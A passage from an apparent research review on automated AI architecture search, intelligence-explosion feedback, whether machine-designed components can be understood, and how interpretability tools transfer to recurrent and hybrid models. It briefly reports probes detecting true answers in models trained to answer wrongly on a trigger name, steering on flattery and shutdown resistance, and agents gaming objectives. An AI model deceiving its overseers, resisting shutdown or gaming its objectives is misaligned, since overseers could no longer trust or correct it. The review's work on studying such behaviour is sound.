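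GovAI's paper presents runaway acceleration as more plausible, citing preliminary evidence that the feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. In its simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. But Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors accept that hardware limits, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent runaway acceleration, according to the Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026).

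The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback has been so far. The economist Basil Halperin co-wrote both papers. The 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point. But research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency has not sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

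Architectures can also contribute to the loop by making agents cheaper to run, so a company can run more of them. Machine-found designs may help more here than in training, since many of the searches that led to released models aimed to reduce memory use or running costs. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in an extended version of their model. In that version, it could start a self-sustaining acceleration even if the main loop is too weak to do so. They think this route is weak at present because in the NanoGPT result, spending more on agents soon brought little benefit.

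### The cost of testing at full scale

An agent can write a new layer in minutes, but testing it still requires training a model, and the best design at a small size may not be the best at a large one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers may therefore need a lot of computing power to recognise an architecture that would bring a large gain at full scale. ASI-ARCH's first filter used about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations on each design, around 100,000 times less than the 2023 budget in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, so it could easily have discarded such an architecture.

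More agents would not solve this problem unless computing power for experiments also grew. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments already took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Agents with better judgement could help by choosing more promising designs to test. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is some evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but not that they can tell which architectures will work at full scale.

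Large tests also take time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each cycle of the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Engineers can deploy a faster kernel as soon as they have checked it, but a new architecture usually improves the research agent only after a full training run. Converting a trained model, as Jet-Nemotron does, shortens the wait but restricts the search to designs that can reuse the old weights.

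The dependence on scale may partly reflect what researchers have looked for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people found architectures that do well with large budgets because budgets kept growing. If computing power became scarce, researchers and agents would have more reason to look for architectures that make better use of small training runs, which would also take much less computing power to test.

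## Are machine-designed components harder to understand than human-designed ones?

Testing limits how fast new architectures arrive, but agents already produce designs faster than people can study them. ASI-ARCH wrote 1,773 layers in one search, and studying each for one working day would take a researcher about seven years. Many people also worry that machine-made designs will be stranger than human ones, leaving companies dependent on networks nobody can explain.

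The evidence only partly supports the claim that machine-designed components are harder to understand than human-designed ones. A few searches have produced designs that remained hard to understand even after long analysis. But the best-known machine-found components for training language models turned out to be simple once people had removed the parts that did nothing. Engineers have also adopted some important human designs without knowing why they work.

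### Code, reasons and weights

Understanding a component can mean reading its code, knowing why the design works, or knowing what its weights do after training. In Gated DeltaNet, the linear-attention layer that corrects its memory and lets it decay, anyone who knows some linear algebra can follow the update rule and calculate what the memory will return. Knowing why the design works means explaining what decay and error correction each contribute, and predicting what goes wrong if either is removed. Knowing what the weights do means identifying, for example, which details of a contract one head stores and how later layers use them.

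People can always read a component's code in principle, because a computer has to be able to run it. The weights are hard to understand whoever designed the architecture, because training sets them either way. Matthew Carter's 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem* makes a similar distinction. It is concerned with whether people will understand what AI systems discover, rather than whether they can see inside the systems themselves.

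The worry about machine design is therefore mostly about reasons, and it rests on four premises:

1. Search rewards performance, not clarity.
2. It therefore accepts complicated designs.
3. Complicated designs are harder to explain.
4. People will use them anyway.

### A circuit with disconnected parts

The most striking evidence that machine-designed components can be harder to understand comes from electronics. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections software can set. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock to time the tones, and each cell reacted in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones changed.

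The search could use 100 cells, controlled by 1,800 bits. It kept 50 designs at a time and ran each on the real chip for five seconds. After two to three weeks, the best design separated the tones perfectly.

Thompson then had a program fix cells at constant values, one after another, and check whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit's performance also depended on the temperature and on its exact position on the chip. When he moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

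A later study, *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, explained part of the circuit's logic but made the rest look even odder. All the activity the researchers could detect stopped within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output correctly reflected the pulse's length. The researchers could not reproduce this in a simulation or in a copy made from separate chips.

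Thompson's circuit couldn't be understood even at the most basic level. He had all 1,800 bits, but they didn't determine what the circuit would do, because its behaviour also depended on the physics of one piece of silicon. Neural architectures don't have this problem, because a program specifies its arithmetic completely, apart from small rounding differences, and two layers can't affect each other through the power supply.

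The lack of separate parts could carry over to machine-designed architectures. Thompson points out that human engineers break a system into pieces they can understand one at a time and restrict how the pieces interact. Evolution tests only the whole system, so nothing in the process favours such a division. A transformer's layers all interact through the residual stream, so an architecture could be hard to divide into separate parts even if its code is readable.

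Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes another experiment with evolved circuits, in this case oscillators, in which even the designs that followed the rules were often hard to analyse afterwards. But the same article mentions algorithms that arrived at designs inventors had already patented, so evolution can also produce something an engineer would recognise.

### Wireless chips that work for unclear reasons

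In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits* (2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of tiny metal patches would affect radio signals. Software then searched for patterns with the desired effect. The resulting designs look like random blots. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said in Princeton's announcement that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

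The laws of electromagnetism apply to machine-designed chip patterns as they do to any antenna, so engineers can simulate each design and measure the finished chip. But they can't explain the design in terms of familiar parts, which would show them what to change for a slightly different result. The search space probably explains much of this difficulty. Each design is a grid of patches that can be metal or empty, and nothing in the search favours recognisable parts. Architecture searches, by contrast, usually work with larger units that already have a known purpose, such as a matrix multiplication or a gate.

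### Clutter and entanglement

Searches over programs often produce designs that are longer than necessary. An instruction that does nothing doesn't lower the score, so there is little pressure to remove it. Primer's winning program contained several useless instructions, and two small changes accounted for most of its gain.

Lion is an even clearer case. It is an optimiser, the part of the training recipe that turns errors into adjustments of the weights, and Google researchers described its discovery in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Evolution started from a standard optimiser and produced a program with many redundant statements. Software removed those that had no effect. The researchers then cut further steps, including an arcsine function, after checking that the results didn't get worse. What remained was this:

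c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here w is a weight, g is its gradient (the direction in which the error rises), and m is the running average of past gradients. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade. The sign function keeps only the direction of c, so the first term in the bracket is 1 or −1, or 0 if c is exactly zero. The constant λ sets how strongly the rule pulls each weight towards zero, and η is the step size.

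For example, if m is 0.02, g is −0.1 and β₁ is 0.9, then c is 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008. The weight therefore goes down by η, before the pull towards zero is applied, even though the latest gradient alone would have pushed it up.

This is simpler than Adam, the most common optimiser, which keeps two running averages for every weight. A theoretical explanation followed within a year, when *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (2023) showed that Lion in effect minimises the error while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. The limit follows from the formula. If λ is 0.1 and a weight has grown to 12, then λw is 1.2, which is larger than the sign term can be. The weight therefore shrinks whatever the gradient is, until it is back within the limit of 10.

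Evolution can favour designs in which only a few cells matter, because random changes are less likely to damage their copies. Thompson suggested this as a possible reason why so few of his cells mattered. Each new design in his experiment had an average of 2.7 changed bits out of 1,800. If every bit in all 100 cells had mattered, only about 7% of copies would have escaped damage, compared with about 42% if only 32 cells mattered.

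Clutter is therefore not a serious obstacle, since people or software can delete instructions and test what happens. Entanglement is a bigger obstacle because changes that affect one another may need to be tested in combination. Removing each of n changes in turn takes n extra runs, but testing every combination takes 2ⁿ runs, which is 16 for four changes and about 137 billion for 37.

Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran into a mild form of this problem with computer hardware in *ArchAgent*. They used AlphaEvolve, Google's program-improving system, to write rules for a processor's cache, the small, fast memory on the chip. The rules decide which data to discard when the cache is full. After 18 days the system had produced Policy31, a rule that beat the best earlier one by 0.9%.

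Some of Policy31 is easy to explain. One addition keeps a counter from 0 to 3 for each block of data, raises it whenever a program uses the block, and makes blocks with high counts less likely to be discarded. Another handles new data more cautiously when the cache is under pressure. Together, these two gave most of the improvement. The other two helped only slightly, and only when everything else was present.

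Gupta and colleagues found this out by testing the parts themselves, and they expect such work to remain a bottleneck for machine-made designs. The work is necessary because a score alone can be misleading. An earlier candidate, Policy12, seemed to beat the best human rule by 3 to 4%, but only because a flaw in the simulator let some data vanish without being written to memory.

### Optimisers made of weights

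Some searches produce a neural network instead of a formula. A learned optimiser, for example, is a small network that takes in gradients and outputs adjustments to another network's weights. Its behaviour is set by training, so there is no short rule to read, and researchers have to explain it by studying its own weights.

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues studied several learned optimisers in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020). They treated each optimiser as a system whose state changes over time and examined how that state responded to different gradients. They found that the optimisers had learned several techniques people already used: momentum, which carries part of the last adjustment into the next one; limits on the effect of very large gradients; and step sizes that change during training or adapt to the problem.

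This is good evidence that an automated process can rediscover sensible methods even when nobody asks for a readable result. But the optimisers had learned on small, simple tasks, where researchers could examine their internal states in detail. The study is much weaker evidence about a language model with billions of weights. It also helped that the researchers already knew what momentum looks like, because a method without a human counterpart would have been harder to recognise.

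### Can a search reward clarity?

A search can be designed to favour clarity. Gupta and colleagues first instructed AlphaEvolve to produce explainable rules, but the language models sometimes did not follow this instruction and produced thousands of lines of changes. The researchers then penalised long programs and automatically discarded any that exceeded a length limit. They report that the results became much easier to explain and needed less manual testing.

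Shorter rules can also perform better. On a set of programs from Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve's starting rule made the processor 9.5% slower than a very simple standard rule did. In one run, the search removed all the main parts of the starting rule and ended up with a simpler rule, close to an older human design called SHiP but with two refinements. Compared with the standard rule, the new rule made the processor 8.2% faster and SHiP made it 2.9% faster.

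ASI-ARCH's score also rewarded clarity to some extent, because its language-model judge rated elegance and complexity. Xu and colleagues used Gated DeltaNet, a human design, as the top of the judge's scale. The ratings rose steadily throughout the search, which could mean the designs became clearer, or only that the search got better at producing designs that this judge rated highly.

The judge seems to have been a weak check on complexity. The finalists use mostly familiar parts, but the gates that combine them can be elaborate. One finalist's gate adds separate scores for the token, the head and the whole layer, and needs two further mechanisms to keep it stable. That finalist barely improved on DeltaNet, so the search accepted a lot of complexity for almost no measured benefit, while the best finalist has simpler gates.

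Agents may also write designs in a form that software can check. Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, claims that its agents designed a processor called Frostbite almost from scratch. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, the agents' early plan was a 141-page document in English, which they later replaced with a specification in the company's own language. Software translates that specification into Lean, a proof checker. The company says this prevents many errors and makes it harder for agents to game their objectives.

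People can't necessarily read a specification that a machine can check. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports that formally checking 31 hardware blocks produced more than 800,000 lines of Lean code, or about 26,000 lines per block. People can trust a proof without reading it if the checker accepts it, but they need to read the statement it proves. Otherwise they may have a valid proof that the circuit meets the wrong specification. A proof of correctness also doesn't explain why the design is efficient.

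People can understand why Frostbite is efficient, though. It is based on interaction nets, a model of computation from 1990 in which a program is a graph and each step rewrites one pair of connected nodes. The pairs never overlap, so the processor can rewrite many of them at once, or in any order, and still get the same answer. In one example, a small chess puzzle takes 3,183 operations, but the longest chain that must run in order has only 262, so about 12 can run at a time on average.

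The energy figures fit this explanation. Excluding the clock, fetching and preparing instructions takes 27% of the energy in the conventional processor used for comparison and 6% in Frostbite. Tom's Hardware also mentions a feature that no human specified, in which an idle part of the chip takes work from a busy neighbouring part. Programmers have long used the same technique, called work stealing.

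So the agents may have designed an unusual processor that people can still understand. All the evidence comes from simulation, and most of it from a company promoting its own product. *В 4,6 раза эффективнее обычного процессора* (2026), a Russian news report from November, says a real chip is months or perhaps years away. The agents tried 58 changes to the design and kept 37, so explaining what each one contributes would take much more work than explaining the main idea.

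### Human designs without an explanation

Comparisons between machine and human designs often assume that people know why their own designs work. The feed-forward block in Llama 3 is a counterexample. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, proposed it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃)W₂

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU, and the entry-by-entry product ⊙ lets one copy of the input act as a gate for the other. Shazeer tried several versions of this block and found they improved language models. He offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Many developers have since adopted the block because it works in their tests, and a search selects designs on the same basis.

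The explanation for a human-designed component may also be wrong. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, became standard in image models after 2015. Its inventors argued that it helps by keeping the range of each layer's inputs stable, and many engineers accepted this explanation. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues made the inputs unstable after the rescaling, and the networks still trained about as well as before. They proposed that the technique instead makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change.

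These cases strongly support the premise that people will use designs they can't explain. Carter notes a similar case in medicine, where millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over some 70 years although researchers still don't fully know how it works. This fits poorly with his later claim that discoveries nobody can interpret can't be deployed. Reliable evidence that something works has often been enough for people to use it, and a company that could cut its training costs by a third would probably not wait for an explanation.

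Human designers have an advantage because they usually change one or two things at a time, as in the series from linear attention to DeltaNet to Gated DeltaNet, which makes the reason for each gain easier to test. Their designs also tend to stay in use long enough for other people to study them. For example, researchers corrected the explanation of why batch normalisation works because the method was still worth studying three years after it was introduced.

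### How far the evidence reaches

These cases suggest that how hard a design is to understand depends more on the search space and what happens after the search than on whether a machine did the searching. Thompson let evolution use any physical effect in the chip, and the Princeton search worked with patches that had no individual purpose. Primer and Lion came from programs made of standard operations, and people simplified the results. An architecture search can follow the example of Primer and Lion if its designers give it readable parts and budget for the extra tests.

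Thompson's circuit, Lion and Primer aren't typical results, so they don't show how often searches produce something incomprehensible. Thompson's circuit is famous because it is so strange, while Lion and Primer are well known partly because other engineers could copy them in a few lines of code. A design that nobody could simplify would have been less likely to spread, especially if its advantage was small.

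It is even harder to draw conclusions about more capable agents. Today's agents mostly combine ideas from human papers, which makes their designs easier to read. This reliance on human ideas is a limitation that could disappear as agents improve. Carter draws a comparison with chess, where grandmasters can't fully explain the best programs' moves but trust them because the programs win. People could come to trust a sufficiently good architecture in the same way.

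More capable agents might also be better at explaining their designs, as ASI-ARCH's agents already try to do. A fluent explanation can still be wrong, as the first account of batch normalisation was, so the agents would have to support theirs with predictions that people or other software could test, such as how much a model's recall will fall if a particular path is removed.

Nobody has to study the designs a search rejects, which makes the number of designs less of a problem. One person spending a day on each could study ASI-ARCH's 105 best layers in about five months, and a company would use only one or two. But designs build on each other. Of the best layers ASI-ARCH found after its first 900 experiments, Xu and colleagues traced about 78% to parents from those 900. If agents kept extending one line of designs and companies adopted a new version every few months, each version could inherit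 unexplained changes from the last.

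## Do the tools for interpreting transformers work on other architectures?

Someone who understands a component's code and why its design works still has to find out what a trained model does with it. Researchers have built tools to find this out in transformers. Many work on other architectures with little change, because they need only a vector that passes from layer to layer, and nearly every modern design has one. But the tools that show how information moves between tokens depend on attention. Researchers have begun to rebuild these for components with a fixed-size memory, so far mostly on small models and simple tasks.

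### What each tool needs

An attention map is the table of softmax weights in one head. It shows which earlier tokens the head took information from. The model computes it anyway, so a researcher only has to save it. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how much these weights explain, according to a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Heads can also work together in a circuit, a group of parts that carries out one task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known example, the induction head. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. A head in an early layer adds a record of the preceding token to the vector for "Curie". A head in a later layer uses that record in its keys to find "Curie" and copies it as the likely next word. This resembles the copying method in Jelassi and colleagues' proof.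 Researchers confirm a circuit by switching off its heads or replacing their outputs and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Other tools work on the vectors in the residual stream, the running total that layers add to:

- A linear probe looks for a direction that stands for a concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of averaging a model's internal values while it processes texts about cats. A researcher can then measure how far any new vector points that way.
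- A steering vector is the average difference between the vectors for examples of a behaviour and for examples of its opposite. Adding it to the residual stream makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less likely.
- The logit lens applies the model's final step to a vector from a middle layer, which gives the token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a small trained correction, one for each layer.
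- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, in the hope that each entry stands for one concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many readable entries from a transformer with a single layer.

Researchers can also study single neurons, which are the entries of the longer vector in the middle of a feed-forward block. They collect the texts that activate a neuron most and look for what those texts have in common.

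| Tool | What the architecture must have | Usable without attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | Softmax attention | Only after rewriting the layer's formula |
| Circuits of attention heads | Heads with queries and keys | Only after choosing new parts to study |
| Linear probes | A vector at each layer | Yes |
| Steering vectors | A vector at each layer | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | A vector at each layer | Yes, but not for a matrix memory |
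| Logit lens and tuned lens | A running total that layers add to | Yes |
| Reading neurons | A feed-forward block | Yes |

The head-level tools can still work on a model that differs greatly from a standard transformer if it keeps attention. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) applied them to masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right.

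Conversely, a design that keeps attention can still cause problems for tools that seem to assume little about the architecture. The logit lens assumes that the final vector is the middle vector plus whatever the later layers add. Kimi K3's Attention Residuals and DeepSeek-V4's parallel streams both replace that single running total, so the plain logit lens loses its justification. A probe or a tuned lens could probably still work on such models, because it learns from whatever vectors it is given.

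### Early tests on recurrent models

The first broad test, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), came soon after Mamba and applied steering, the tuned lens and probes to Mamba and RWKV models with up to 7 billion weights. It excluded hybrids, so attention layers could not account for the results.

Steering worked about as well as it does on transformers, where it does not always work well. The experimenters compared a Mamba model of 2.8 billion weights with BTLM, a transformer of similar size and training data, on questions about behaviours such as flattery and resistance to being shut down. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and steering towards or away from flattery did almost nothing in either. The tuned lens also behaved as it does in transformers, with predictions that improved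 steadily from layer to layer.

Paulo and colleagues gave the probes a harder test. They trained models to answer wrongly when a prompt contained the name Bob and correctly when it contained the name Alice. A probe trained only on prompts containing Alice's name could find the right answer in Mamba's vectors even when Bob's name made the model answer wrongly. Probes trained on easy questions scored above 70% on difficult ones, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. This matters for safety because it suggests a probe could sometimes reveal that a recurrent model contains better information than its answer reflects.

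They also steered the recurrent state itself, which a transformer doesn't allow in the same form. They computed a steering vector for the state from one prompt asking for French and another asking for English, and added it once, just before the reply. RWKV then wrote a story in French about a dog. Ordinary steering has to change the vector of every token as the model writes, while a change to the state carries forward. Using both kinds of steering together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

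These results cover tools that detect or change something in a model. Paulo and colleagues did not test methods for finding the circuits that explain how the model produces it.

### Tracing information through a shared memory

A transformer's cache has a separate entry for each token, so a researcher can change one entry and watch the effect. A recurrent layer stores information from all the past tokens in a single matrix, called its state. Barez and colleagues list questions that did not arise in earlier work on transformers, including how such states store information and how to trace an effect from one update to the next.

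In the earlier delta-rule example, where 3 and then 5 were stored under one key, the sources of the stored value can't be recovered from the state alone. When the layer corrected half the error, a read returned 4, of which 1.5 came from the first token and 2.5 from the second. A single write of 4 would leave the same memory. A third token with the same key could also erase both contributions.

A researcher who has the whole text can work the sources out by going back through the updates. In linear attention with decay, the output for the current query q is

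o = Σᵢ (αᵢ₊₁ ⋯ α_now)(kᵢ·q) vᵢ

where α is the decay at each step. The two brackets together play the part of an attention weight for token i, although the model never computes that number and it can be negative. With the delta rule, the weight also depends on the keys of all the tokens in between. *LaTIM* (2025) rewrites the computation of both Mamba versions in this token-by-token way, so that methods designed for attention maps can run on the result. Earlier attempts, it notes, did not follow the contributions across layers in such detail.

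Sparse autoencoders must be adapted differently, because a token's update to a Gated DeltaNet memory is a matrix, the product of a key and a value, while an ordinary autoencoder's entries are vectors. The matrix can be flattened into a vector of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, but an entry in that form may mix several updates and can't replace a single one. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) therefore introduces an autoencoder whose entries, called atoms, are each the product of two vectors. An atom needs only 256 numbers and has the same shape as one update.

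Young tested the atoms on Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest of the Qwen3.5 hybrids. At each of 4,851 positions, he ran the model once with one real update replaced by the matching atom and once with the update deleted. The atom kept the model's predictions closer to normal in 92.4% of cases. Deletion is easy to improve on because it removes the whole update, so the size of the improvement is more informative. In one layer, the typical disturbance to the predictions with the atom was 37% of that from deletion, but in the other two layers it was more than 70%, so the atoms there captured only a minor part of what the updates did.

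He also derived a formula for what an atom with key a and value v does to the score of a candidate next word:

change in score ≈ (product of the decay factors since the write) × (a·q) × (v·u)

Here q is the current query and u is the vector the model uses to score that word. If every decay factor is 0.9, 35% of the effect is left after ten tokens. For the eight atoms he checked, the formula accounted for about 98% of the variation in the measured changes. The formula ignores the delta rule's corrections, so it works best when later tokens have unrelated keys. It should be least accurate when later text revises an earlier statement, which is the case the delta rule is designed to handle.

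The method has not scaled well so far. On a model with 4 billion weights, the atoms did no better than chance, which Young attributes to the way he trained them. On a small Mamba-2 model, the replacement test succeeded 88.1% of the time, but the formula failed. When he retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the atoms came out the same.

Autoencoders have similar trouble on transformers, and they keep these weaknesses when applied to a new architecture. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams mapping the same model got different results, and *Methodological disaster zone* notes that autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for such methods.

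### A circuit shared between linear and full attention

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) give the clearest account of a circuit in a hybrid model. They gave models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as mango=wood and cherry=steel, and asked for the value of one key. Most of their experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, which has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 full-attention layers.

They first cut the network off at different depths to find the attention layer where the right answer appears. When cut off at layer 18 or earlier, the model did no better than guessing. Adding layer 19, an attention layer, brought it two thirds of the way to full accuracy. On its own, this result would have confirmed the usual view that attention does the retrieval.

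They then took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, one about banana and one about ginger, and copied the output of a group of linear layers from the banana prompt into the ginger prompt. When they copied the output of the three layers just before layer 19, the model answered the banana question instead of the ginger question in 99% of cases. No other group had any effect. Copying only the recurrent memory of these three layers gave the same result, also in 99% of cases. The linear layers thus hold the item to look for and use it to build the query, and the attention layer looks it up. A researcher who studied only the attention maps would see the lookup but not how the linear layers determine it.

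Removing the three layers, or copying only one of them, would not have revealed this result. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three, the model still answered every question correctly. The weight that layer 19 gave to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers made up for the loss. Copying any one of the three layers alone also had no effect.

The same circuit exists in IBM's Granite 4.0, a separately trained hybrid with Mamba-2 layers. When Zeng and colleagues removed the query-building layers from a Granite model with 1 billion weights, accuracy dropped to 1%. Replacing them with the corresponding layers from a small Qwen model, with only a linear conversion between the two models' vectors, restored accuracy to 92%. This is strong evidence that models with different update rules can learn the same division of labour, so findings about one hybrid may help explain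 others.

The task is very simple, however, and the circuit gets more complicated in larger models. In Qwen3.5-27B, copying any single group of layers could not redirect the answer, so the researchers had to copy five groups together. Many large hybrids are also mixtures of experts. Barez and colleagues point out that replacing a value in these models can change which experts later layers select, so it is hard to separate the effect of the value from the effect of the change in experts.

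### One signature, two sets of heads

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026), a study of Mamba without any attention, gives more reason for caution. Transformers often put a lot of attention on the first token of a text, because the weights in each head have to sum to 1 even when there is nothing useful to look up. Mamba shows a related pattern in Δ, the number that controls how strongly a token writes to the state. Δ tends to be large at the start of a text and at line breaks. Jiang and Zhang asked whether the parts of the model with the largest Δ at these points are the ones that matter for its behaviour.

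In Mamba-1 they were. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion weights, switching off the 5% of heads that this method selected cut the number of texts in which the model found a hidden item from 30 out of 30 to none. But a second set of heads, which shared only 13 of its 254 members with the first, had at least as large an effect on predictions at the start of a text. The signal that identified the heads was evidently not the mechanism by which they worked, because disturbing Δ itself changed the loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the output of the same heads changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 (a rise of 1 multiplies perplexity by 2.7).

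Jiang and Zhang suggest that the difference arises because Mamba-2 uses one Δ for a whole head, so each head has to serve several purposes, whereas Mamba-1 uses one for each channel. A control experiment was consistent with this, and four transformers did not show the same pattern. If this explanation is right, a modest change between two versions of one architecture, the kind that architecture searches make all the time, was enough to make an established method misleading.

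It is less clear how closely circuits resemble each other across more distant designs. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared circuits in Mamba and transformers and reported a similarity of 0.78 in activations but only 0.23 in function. These scores depend heavily on how researchers define them, but such a wide gap suggests that similar activations are weak evidence of a similar mechanism.

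### Are neurons readable after all?

Most hybrids and many other designs keep feed-forward blocks. If people could directly interpret the neurons in those blocks, they could understand a good part of a new model, whatever replaced attention.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that this is largely possible. The usual view is that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron to save space, which is why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. In the convolutional image network InceptionV1, a famous example is a neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped contours. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's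 face or a snail's shell.

He thinks neurons grow by generalising. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself". Another responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. This mix looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found that both contained words with "pr". The second case is quite persuasive because the decoding could have contradicted his explanation.

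His main figures come from Qwen3-32B, a transformer. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes his estimate that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He also estimates that about 70% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older transformer, have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The sampling error on the 70% is about 2 points, so the main uncertainty is in what counts as one meaning.

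Cammarata also reports similar results for Kimi K3, the most relevant here of the models he examined. SemiAnalysis counts 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention, and 24 of full attention in K3, so readable neurons apparently wouldn't require full attention in every layer. The details for K3 are still to come in a companion paper. Reading neurons also explains only the feed-forward blocks, not what the 69 linear-attention layers keep in their memories.

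Other researchers have objected to the larger claims. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to mix meanings. He also worries that neurons with harmless meanings could together do something harmful. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen preliminary.

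Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for working with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so researchers can trace a circuit without a second network. This makes neurons a practical unit of study, but the result doesn't show how many of them have a meaning people can state.

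Cammarata lists bad architecture, poor training data and poor tools among the possible reasons some neurons are hard to read. This suggests that architecture could affect readability and that a search could take readability into account, but the published parts of his audit don't compare architectures that had the same training.

### How long the tools took to arrive

The delay between a design and the tools for it has become shorter:

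| Architecture | Introduced | Tool | Available | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | Mathematical framework for circuits | December 2021 | 4.5 years |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Sparse autoencoder, one-layer model | October 2023 | 6.3 years |
| Mamba | December 2023 | Steering, tuned lens and probes | April 2024 | 4 months |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Sparse autoencoder for the state | May 2026 | 17 months |
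| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Retrieval circuit in a hybrid | November 2026 | 23 months |

The improvement is partly because Paulo and colleagues could take their methods from transformer research almost unchanged, while the people who first studied transformers had to invent theirs. So the four months for Mamba is a fair estimate for any new design that keeps a residual stream. A component with a new kind of memory would more likely take one to two years, judging by Gated DeltaNet, and the existing tools for Gated DeltaNet are research prototypes. The delays are only three and nine months if measured from the release of the Qwen3.5 models in February 2026, but developers had used Gated DeltaNet in a large model before then.

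Interpretability tools should be quicker to adapt to close relatives of a known component. KDA has separate decay factors, so Young's formula would need a list of decay products instead of a single product. Existing tools for analyzing vectors could presumably work on the running vector in Context-First DeltaNet. Adapting tools to a component that shared neither the matrix memory nor the residual stream would take longer.

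Developers are also revising their models faster than this. Moonshot released the weights of K3 on 27 July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro, which changed attention in 24 layers, 100 days later on 4 November (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). That is enough time to repeat the probes on a new version but probably not to work out a new circuit.

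## Would a new architecture hide reasoning that can now be read?

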